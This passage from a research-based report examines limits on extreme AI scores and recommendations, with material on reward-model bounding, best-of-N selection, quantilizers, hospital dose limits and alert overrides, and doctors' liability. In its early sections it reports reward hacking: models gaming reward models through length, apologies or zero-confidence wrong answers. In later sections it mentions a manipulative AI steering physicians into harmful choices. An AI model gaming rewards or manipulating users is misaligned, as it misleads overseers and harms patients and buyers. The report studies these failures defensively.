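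Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than exponentially, some models get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. When the heavy tail comes from scoring errors, such a model may be no more useful than the original. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving the answers, provided that quality has no upper limit.

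They point out that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but the bound has to apply to each answer's score. Applying the sigmoid to the average score instead turns the trick's average of 10 into 0.99995, which beats the 0.88 for better answers.

Kwa and colleagues also checked the scores of two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, and one test on random text was ambiguous. This is only mildly reassuring because they note that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

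### Bounded rewards in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several limits on reward scores. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples, using a reward model that agreed with the recorded preference in about 70% of test pairs. Another AI then compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before this training. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

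| Treatment of the score | Win rate | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% | 1.3 |
| Five reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 1.2 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved. As the model found ways to score higher, the running mean rose and raised the ceiling, much as orders rose to 700 when the buyer started each month from the previous month's order. The sigmoid instead compares scores against a fixed reference, the answers the model gave before training. In a separate test, fixed ceilings on the score reduced reward hacking, and lower ceilings worked better.

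Fu and colleagues then tried the sigmoid on four base models with a second set of about 43,000 examples. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero without the sigmoid, but the model trained stably with it. Llama3.1-8B's win rate also collapsed without it but stayed above 60% with it. Qwen3-4B did well either way. Two of the researchers judged 200 of the comparisons and got win rates close to the AI judge's.

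The sigmoid mostly helped by preventing collapse late in training. It did little to improve the best model reached during training, so a developer who tested often and stopped before the collapse would gain much less from it. It also helped less with GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task.

GRPO can undo a bound completely. It converts each reward to

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

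Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and receive small bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. After the conversion, their rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making the bonuses ten times smaller gives the same rewards. If the last attempt had succeeded and earned another 10 points, the other three would each get about −0.58 and the bonuses would hardly matter.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), AI agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They earned 10 points for success and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next, which could change the total for a whole task by at most 0.1. Training collapsed in eleven runs that used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, across several model sizes and settings. In the household simulation, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Their success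 rate was 0% or 1% with each of three bonus sizes, the largest ten times the smallest. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of agents without the bonus.

An unbounded score causes a different problem in GRPO, because one outlier inflates the standard deviation and shrinks the differences among the good attempts. *REATS* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, avoids this by replacing a reward of −error with 1 / (1 + k × error). With k = 1 and errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 10, the gap between the best and third-best attempts after GRPO's conversion grows from 0.05 to 0.43.

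Other tests found small effects. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model scored 36.98 on a test of long documents when extreme negative rewards were clipped at −1, compared with 36.23 without clipping. This difference could be due to chance.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares two ways to reward a model for honest confidence. Both give a point for a correct answer, but one subtracts the Brier penalty, which is bounded, and the other subtracts a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit. When the model has a 25% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt earns 0.06 on average with the Brier penalty and −0.31 with the logarithmic one. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 either way. In a toy task, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty answered "−1" with zero confidence. It didn't do this on real questions, where its results were only slightly worse than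 with the Brier penalty.

### When the highest score wins

Some systems skip the training and generate N answers to each question, then return the one with the highest score. A sigmoid makes no difference here. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that the result depends only on the ranking of the answers, which a strictly increasing function leaves unchanged. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at score percentile u, the expected quality of the winner is

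∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Selecting the highest-scoring of 64 answers yields one from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A reward model can be accurate almost everywhere and still lead to bad choices if it is wrong in that 1%.

The result depends on how heavy the tails of the errors are, as it does when a Bayesian buyer receives distant advice. Gui and colleagues show that when answers have bounded quality and errors are independent, picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set keeps improving quality if the errors are normal, but the gains level off if the errors are double exponential. With heavier tails, the top-scoring answer's quality eventually falls back to the average. Even with normal errors, the top-scoring answer can be worse than a random one if bad answers have the largest errors.

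*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the decline begins when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this is about 7 answers. If the means differ by 2 instead, it is about 3,000.

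Such failures were uncommon in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all on the same set of programming problems, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. For three of these reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing one at random.

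Gui and colleagues tested capping the number of answers as a remedy, choosing each cap on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. Setting the cap requires knowing which past answers were correct. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes avoiding this requirement by adjusting caution to the shape of the high scores alone. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but they found that a simpler measure of how far the top scores spread was no better than chance at predicting where a cap would help.

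### Several reward models, or a random choice near the top

If several reward models score each answer and the lowest score is used, a bad answer scores well only if every model overrates it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses this rule, following 2023 work by Coste and colleagues. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists alternatives that use the average score or account for uncertainty, and notes that groups of reward models often take more resources to train or run. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers.

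Using several reward models gives no protection against an error they all share, just as seven answers from the same AI don't, and their agreement then makes the wrong scores look reliable. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so detecting one takes outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

They also bound how much the average score overstates the quality of the best-looking of K answers. Leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to a question, and assuming light-tailed errors, the expected overstatement is at most

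√(2 × variance of the average error × ln K)

For one reward model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, this is 3.0 with 100 answers. Five reward models with independent errors would reduce it to 1.4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, five would reduce it only to 2.5, and adding more could not reduce it below 2.35.

A quantilizer takes possible actions from a base distribution, such as the choices a human buyer might make, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It doesn't need to identify the errors. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it for AI systems whose stated goal leaves out something people care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

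Quantilizing can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of acting as the base distribution would, even counting harms that the score leaves out. If human buyers place a disastrous order one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 10% places one at most one time in 1,000, even if disastrous orders get the highest scores. A system that always picks the highest score might place one every time. Choosing the best of ten answers gives the same tenfold limit, since the factor N · u^(N−1) never exceeds N.

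Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. But a tenfold increase in the risk of each order could raise the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 orders from 10% to 63%. The guarantee also offers little protection if the base distribution itself is dangerous.

### From training to a single recommendation

The optimizer's curse applies when a forecast is selected for being high, so it may not apply to an AI's recommendation of 300 units if that was the only forecast the AI made. But if the AI drew up 100 equally good plans and sent the one with the highest predicted profit, that prediction is likely to be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, even if the plan is for 105 units. A buyer can therefore judge the risk better by asking how many alternatives the AI considered and how it chose among them.

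A model can also get an extreme score in training without making an extreme recommendation. The models in Fu and colleagues' experiment got higher scores by writing longer answers, and the one described at the start of this section did so by apologizing. A model trained on people's approval could learn to give moderate recommendations in a confident tone. Limiting its training scores might reduce this behavior, but capping the size of an order would not.

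Limits on AI recommendations also need a fixed reference. GRPO's division poses a similar danger here, because a purchasing system that caps an AI's forecast and then rescales all its forecasts to the same spread can undo the cap.

Even in training, limiting high scores is a mistake when they are accurate. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to rare high-scoring attempts on tasks such as navigating mazes and speeding up code, which helped keep models from getting stuck on mediocre solutions. A program's running time is easy to measure, so a very high score for speed is more likely to reflect a real improvement than a high score from a model that judges prose.

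## What have hospitals learned from overrides and dose limits?

Limits on decisions usually have to fit into somebody's job, unlike limits on training scores, which work without anyone's cooperation. Hospitals have long used software that checks doctors' orders and nurses' pump settings against fixed rules, such as a maximum daily dose, and responds when an order or setting breaks one. Almost none of this software uses AI.

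Some hospital software shows an alert when an order conflicts with a rule. The clinician can usually override the alert and go ahead with the order. Other limits are built into the machine that delivers the treatment. A "smart" infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, checks the rate a nurse enters against preset limits for that drug. Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, distinguish soft limits, which the user can override after confirming, from hard limits, which the user cannot override.

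In a purchasing system, a soft limit would be like referral, except that the person who placed the order also does the checking. A hard limit would be like rejection. When a nurse enters a rate above a pump's hard limit, the pump forces the nurse to cancel and start over, whereas under a cap it would run at the highest permitted rate. Starting over is sensible for blunders. If a baby should get 0.5 units of a drug and the nurse enters 5, a cap of 2.2 would still deliver more than four times the right dose.

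In a rule-based alert, software checks the clinician's unusual choices, whereas with AI advice the clinician has to check the software's unusual suggestions. Override rates for alerts therefore don't measure how often clinicians reject AI recommendations, but they do show what happens to a limit when busy people have to work with it.

### Are clinicians right to override alerts?

Clinicians override most medication alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. It cites a recent review of allergy alerts that found override rates between 44% and 97%. A high rate is hard to interpret on its own, because either useless alerts or careless clinicians could produce it.

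To tell these apart, someone has to review the overrides. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) did this for high-dose alerts, which are the closest match to a limit on extreme orders. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital, an alert appeared when someone prescribed at least 5% more than the recommended maximum daily dose. Prescribers overrode 93% of 1,525 alerts. Two reviewers judged each override against criteria that specialists had agreed on beforehand, and found 88.8% of the overrides appropriate.

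Many of these doses exceeded the maximums only because the maximums came from a commercial database that nobody had adapted to intensive care, where patients often need more. The reviewers found all 262 overrides for insulin infusions appropriate, as well as 426 of the 429 overrides for continuous infusions, many of which followed the hospital's own guidelines. Only 15 of the 1,418 overrides involved apparent entry errors, such as an extra zero.

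Reviews of other alerts found somewhat more bad overrides.

| Alerts | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| High doses, six intensive care units | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Five types of alert, same units | 88.5% | 81.6% of a sample |
| Allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, a 793-bed hospital over three years | 73.3% | about 60% |

The results behind the averages varied widely by type of alert. At the 793-bed hospital, reviewers judged 98% of overrides appropriate when the alert concerned a duplicate drug, but only 2.2% when it suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

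Even after a hospital adapts the rules, most alerts can still be irrelevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, studied a rule-based system at a German university hospital that had already turned off 12 of its 19 kinds of check. The system still produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists examined 647 of these, mostly ones the system labeled severe, and found that 105 mattered for the patient. Most of the others were correct in general but irrelevant to that patient. For instance, candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium, but the pharmacists saw no need to act on this alert if the patient's potassium was normal.

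Even the strongest warnings are mostly irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. A single combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of the alerts.

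### How much harm follows a bad override?

Wong and colleagues found 11 adverse drug events (injuries from a drug) after the high-dose overrides, none of them fatal. Ten followed overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate, a rate of 1.3 per 100 such overrides, and one followed an override judged inappropriate, a rate of 5.0 per 100.

That comparison is weak evidence because the 5.0 represents a single event among 20 orders. It includes only orders that reached the patient, and only 20 of the inappropriately overridden orders did. If the 11 events had been spread randomly across all 811 orders that reached patients, at least one would have been in the group of 20 about 24% of the time.

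Patients received the drug after only 13% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 63% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught the mistakes after the alert had failed to stop them. A purchasing system that sends its orders straight to the supplier lacks these later checks, so the hospital's low rate of harm is weak evidence of what would happen there.

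The evidence of harm is stronger for other kinds of alert. In the same intensive care units, reviewers found 16.5 actual or possible drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Of the 56 events behind these rates, 52 were only possible injuries. Some of the difference may also come from how the reviewers measured it. Most of the alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the reviewers used heart readings both to judge the override and to identify harm, so a reading that was already abnormal could count as evidence of both an inappropriate override and harm.

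Five of the 11 events in the high-dose study involved a drug the patient had already been taking at home. Critical illness may have changed how the patient's body handled it. The patient's usual dose had become harmful because the situation had changed, just as a starting decision based on past sales can become harmful when the market shifts.

### Alert fatigue

When the threshold for an alert is too low, most alerts are irrelevant and people stop reading them. Hospitals call this alert fatigue.

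Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous. A high threshold flags 40 orders, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If clinicians read 90% of these alerts carefully, they catch 7.2 dangerous orders on average. A low threshold flags 400 orders, including all 10 dangerous ones. If clinicians read only half of these alerts carefully, they catch 5. The low threshold catches more dangerous orders only if clinicians carefully read more than 72% of its 400 alerts.

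In the Alabama data, Masud and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient's recorded reaction was something like a rash or nausea, and 98.5% when it was potentially life-threatening. Doctors there said informally that they often know when a false alert is coming and dismiss it with a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

Many of those overrides were probably right even if nobody read the alert. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, assuming these patients tolerate the drug. They acknowledge that clinicians may have overridden the earlier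 alerts out of habit too.

Clinicians respond to warnings that usually matter. In the Brigham and Women's units, they overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. The second kind may have been more specific to the patient. When the hospital replaced its own carefully tuned system with a commercial one, the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

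At the German hospital, pharmacists filtered the software's alerts, added problems they had found themselves, and discussed the results with doctors on the ward. The doctors accepted 92% of the 244 changes the pharmacists suggested. Nearly two thirds of the 244 suggestions had not come from the software.

A hospital can also remove the alerts that take the most attention for the least benefit. Wong and colleagues propose dropping alerts for continuous infusions that follow hospital guidelines. Continuous infusions made up 30% of the overridden alerts in their study but only three of the 159 inappropriate overrides. They also describe a hospital where two physicians set two limits for each of its 100 most common drugs: a warning at the highest dose anyone would reasonably prescribe, and a block at the highest dose allowable in any circumstances. Researchers then checked both limits against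 a year of the hospital's prescriptions.

The same test would work for a purchasing system that holds any AI-recommended order more than 50 units from the plan. If demand often swings by 60 units, the buyer will approve several held orders a week and may soon approve a false one that is 300 units off just as quickly. Applying the limit to last year's orders before adopting it would show how many sound orders it would have held.

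### Pump limits for newborns

Newborns are at particular risk of overdose because their doses are tiny and depend on their weight, so a misplaced decimal point can easily go unnoticed. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) analyzed three years of pump records from a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati, where nurses started continuous infusions about 370,000 times.

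| Limit | Times exceeded | Nurse canceled or changed the setting | Nurse continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | 2,093 (21%) | 8,075 (79%) |
| Hard maximum | 160 | 160 | not possible |

Nurses hit a hard maximum about once in 2,300 starts. Some of the settings they entered were up to 29 times the maximum, and those for drugs such as fentanyl, insulin and morphine reached between 5 and 24 times. For these drugs, the limit blocked settings that could have killed a baby, while almost never interfering with normal work.

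Melton and colleagues examined 20 of the 160 individually and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses were probably trying to fill the pump's tubing quickly. They could get the pump ready in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour by entering two to four times the dose. If the same proportion held for the rest, about 120 of the 160 were real, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate.

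Nurses could also avoid the dose limits by using the pumps' basic mode, which had none. Nurses ran 13% of infusions in this mode, partly because the pumps' drug library lacked some of the fluids the unit used. A nurse who hit a hard limit could cancel, switch to basic mode and enter the same rate. Even in the normal mode, 40% of the drugs and fluids in the library had no hard maximum. A cap on AI advice would have the same weakness if the buyer could copy the AI's recommendation into a manual order form.

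Alerts appeared in only about 4% of infusion starts, but they came in clusters. In one month, two drugs given to one patient set off 827 alerts, three quarters of the unit's total. A single infusion could set off as many as 34. Nurses overrode 71% of alerts in 2014 and 76% in 2016, and the increase may be a sign of fatigue. Asking once per patient whether a high dose is intentional would have avoided many of the repeated alerts.

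### What a limit on the dose misses

A pump's maximum limits the dose itself, while a cap limits the distance from a starting decision. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (2022), Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues tested soft limits before a neonatal unit in Helsinki began using them. They set most limits 10% above the highest usual dose, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, making the kinds of error that staff had reported.

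| Setting | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Usual doses | 0 of 32 |
| Ten times the intended rate | 32 of 32 |
| Two or five times the intended rate | 38 of 64 |
| Rate intended for a different drug | 24 of 98 |

The limits caught every tenfold error without a false alarm but missed three quarters of the mix-ups between drugs. The usual range for fentanyl is 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the limit was 2.2, so a baby who should get 0.5 could get four times as much without an alert. Babies usually get between 2 and 10 units of dopamine, but because a few need 15, the limit for all of them was 16.5, and a baby who should get 2 could get eight times as much.

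Comparing the pump's setting with the baby's own prescription would catch these errors. Blandford and colleagues describe an earlier study in which observers checked running infusions in a hospital that used ordinary pumps. They found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs, and estimated that smart pumps alone would have prevented only one of these errors. They judged that connecting the pumps to the electronic prescriptions would have made more of them preventable. This supports measuring the shift from a starting decision instead of setting one maximum for everyone. But this works only if the starting decision is right, and in three of the six decimal errors that Helsinki staff reported, the mistake was in the order itself.

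The Helsinki unit decided against hard limits for the test, because intensive care patients occasionally need more than the usual maximum.

### The trial of a nearly hard stop

A randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania shows what can go wrong when a limit is hard to override. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists were already phoning doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept prescribing both.

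*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners either to the usual phone calls or to a new alert that blocked the second drug. Clinicians who saw the alert could call the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia. They gave this reason for only seven alerts.

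The alert changed what clinicians did. The desired response was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes, and clinicians responded that way to 111 of the 194 alerts (57%). In the comparison group, where the software recorded 148 conflicts without showing the alert, clinicians did not reorder the drug in 13.5% of cases. The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, so the effect of even a nearly hard stop can wear off.

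Four of the 52 patients whose orders the alert affected, about one in 13, went without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two missed warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine also reported that none of them came to harm.

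The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these delays. At the start, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

It isn't clear that stopping was the right decision. Strom and Schinnar point out that nobody knew whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because the researchers had not reviewed how many patients bled after getting both drugs. A patient's record can show a delayed treatment but not a bleed that the alert prevented. Similarly, a company that capped its AI's recommendations would notice the sales it lost to the cap more easily than the bad orders the cap prevented.

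A hard limit suits cases in which legitimate exceptions are very rare and mistakes can be corrected quickly. The pumps' limits met both conditions, because almost no baby needs 29 times the maximum dose and a nurse who mistypes a rate can correct it on the spot. But doctors sometimes have good reasons to prescribe warfarin and the antibiotic together, and to do so they had to reach a pharmacist.

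TechTarget reports similar findings from a 2018 systematic review of hard stops by Powers and colleagues. In one of the reviewed studies, clinicians probably accepted the hard stops because they were infrequent. The reviewers concluded that hard stops have an important role, but that hospitals should involve users in designing them and look carefully for harm. The researchers in Pennsylvania found the four delays because they checked for them every month.

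### Overriding an AI

Clinicians may treat AI advice differently from rule-based alerts. They dismiss most alerts, but in the experiment with a manipulative AI, physicians made a harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. One likely reason is that an alert gives the same message for every patient who fits a rule, and clinicians have learned that it is usually irrelevant. A chatbot gives reasons specific to the patient, and it is often right. High override rates for alerts therefore don't show that doctors will resist bad AI advice.

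Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions, including that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify, so AI that reads scans remains under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for devices. A discount that turned a reported 97% into 64% without telling the doctor would make independent review harder, so the doctor should see both numbers.

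A doctor who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong may also face greater legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

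*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which mock jurors considered two cases of a radiologist missing a problem. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% of the jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed it. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, told Brown University that missing something the AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

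The AI was right in both cases, so the figures don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm. But a radiologist reading a scan doesn't yet know whether the AI is right. Bernstein worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering extra scans and exams whenever an AI flags something. This fear of liability would make it easier for an AI to steer doctors toward unnecessary scans, because they would have a personal reason not to discount its warnings.

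Jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they learned how often the AI makes mistakes. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports this effect. This makes sense because an AI flag is much weaker evidence that a radiologist was careless if the AI also flags many healthy scans.

The order in which the radiologist works also affects whether jurors find the radiologist at fault. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, presented a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist concluded there was none. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical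 malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single reading and 53% after two.

Discounting an AI's advice requires a decision made before seeing that advice, and the first reading provides one. In this experiment, it also protected the person who disagreed with the AI, even though the conclusion was the same and equally wrong. But a first reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons hospitals buy these tools.

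Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators.

A hospital that adopts a discount makes part of this decision in advance for all its doctors. Suppose it treats any AI report above 64% as 64%, so a doctor skips a test, and the patient turns out to be sick. The patient's lawyer could show the jury that the AI originally reported 97%. Neither jury experiment tested a rule like this, but the results suggest that a hospital could prepare by recording the doctor's own assessment before the AI's report appears and keeping evidence of the AI's false alarms to show why it set the limit.

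## What is lost when the extreme recommendation is right?

Any limit on advice causes some loss when the advice is right, as when a hospital's policy of discounting extreme recommendations leads a doctor to skip a test for a patient who is sick. The size of the loss depends on how often the extreme advice is right and how much harm comes from falling short of it. Both are easy to quantify for a purchase order.

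### The price of ordering 150

Suppose this time that each missing unit costs $2, each unsold unit costs $1, and demand will be either 100 or 300. The plan is to order 100, but the AI recommends 300.

| Order | Cost if demand is 100 | Cost if demand is 300 | Average cost if the AI is right with probability 0.8 | Average cost if the AI is right with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (ignore the AI) | $0 | $400 | $320 | $80 |
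| 150 (cap of 50) | $50 | $300 | $250 | $100 |
| 300 (follow the AI) | $200 | $0 | $40 | $160 |

With the reliable AI, the cap costs $210 more per order than following the advice. With the unreliable one it saves $60, but ignoring the AI would save another $20. The cap isn't the cheapest choice in either case, and no other probability would make it so. If p is the probability that the AI is right, the average cost of ordering q units, for any q from 100 to 300, is

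2p(300 − q) + (1 − p)(q − 100)

Each extra unit between 100 and 300 changes the average cost by 1 − 3p dollars. If p is above one third, each extra unit lowers the average cost, so the buyer should order 300. If p is below one third, each extra unit raises it, so the buyer should order 100. At exactly one third, all orders from 100 to 300 have the same average cost, about $133.

This result assumes only two possible levels of demand. If demand were equally likely to be anything from 100 to 300, the buyer should order 233 units, the point at which the chance of selling one more falls to one third. But the choice between a planned order of 100 and a recommended order of 300 often depends on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a competitor has closed, and an order of 150 is then wrong either way.

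The recommendation needs only a one-third chance of being right to be worth following. Suppose an honest AI that recommends 300 is right 80% of the time and a manipulative one never is. Following the recommendation is still cheaper on average until manipulative AIs send more than 58% of such recommendations. This limit depends on the buyer's costs. If an unsold unit cost $2 and a missing one $1, the recommendation would need a two-thirds chance of being right, and the limit would fall to 17%.

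A partial shift makes more sense when the buyer can't put a number on p and wants to limit regret, meaning the difference between what an order costs and what the best order would have cost. The best order costs nothing in this example, so the regret is just the cost. It is q − 100 if demand is 100 and 2(300 − q) if demand is 300. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at

q = 700 / 3, or about 233

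That order costs about $133 however demand turns out. The cap could cost as much as $300, more than the $200 at risk from following the AI outright. An order of 150 would minimize the worst-case regret only if an unsold unit cost three times as much as a missing one.

The order of 233 goes two thirds of the way from the plan to the recommendation, and with these costs the same fraction applies however distant the recommendation is. Minimizing regret therefore leads to a fractional weight, and a manipulator can get around any such weight by exaggerating. One who wants an order of 300 can recommend 400. The calculation also assumes that demand will equal either the plan or the recommendation, which is generous when the recommendation is a million units. A cap avoids both problems, but it causes a loss every time a large recommendation is right, whereas the Influence Limiter loses honest information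 mainly when an adviser is new.

### People who override algorithms

To decide whether a cap is worthwhile, the buyer needs to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees sharply with the plan. Studies of people who override algorithms are the closest evidence, because overriding an algorithm has the same result as rejecting its advice.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers saw the results but could hire whomever they liked. An earlier version of the paper, covering 131 locations that adopted the test at different times, reports that testing increased the time workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more overrides hired workers who left sooner. Some overrides may have had benefits that length of stay doesn't measure.

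*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, who made up about 16% of cases. Judges were most likely to reject the algorithm when its score was most extreme, overriding more than half of its recommendations to detain, compared with about 12% of those to release.

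A lenient judge releases more people, so more of them will usually miss court or get arrested, even if she is good at telling who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if free, but the researchers could estimate it because cases reach judges more or less at random, so stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants.

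On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The good judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. They didn't override it less often than the other judges, or for visibly different defendants. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

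A cap uses none of the private information that helped the best judges, because it responds only to distance. But neither the job test nor the bail algorithm was designed to steer anyone, so the two studies measure only what is lost by overriding an honest adviser. The buyer also has to weigh the harm a cap may prevent when the adviser is manipulative.

Following an algorithm too readily also has drawbacks. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who had a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. This effect came from the more experienced recruiters, and the weaker AI may have kept them paying attention.

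### Correct advice that doctors ignored

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight radiologists give an AI that is more accurate than most of them. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Judged against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

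Access to the AI moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, but it didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, which suggests that the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. A simple statistical combination of each radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' behavior:

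new log-odds = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

Two independent pieces of evidence should each get a weight of 1 when combined. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 30% chance of it, and the AI reports 1%. With full weights, the radiologist's estimate would drop to just under 4%. With the fitted weights, it drops only to 20%. The right figure is probably a little above 4%, because the radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray and their evidence overlaps.

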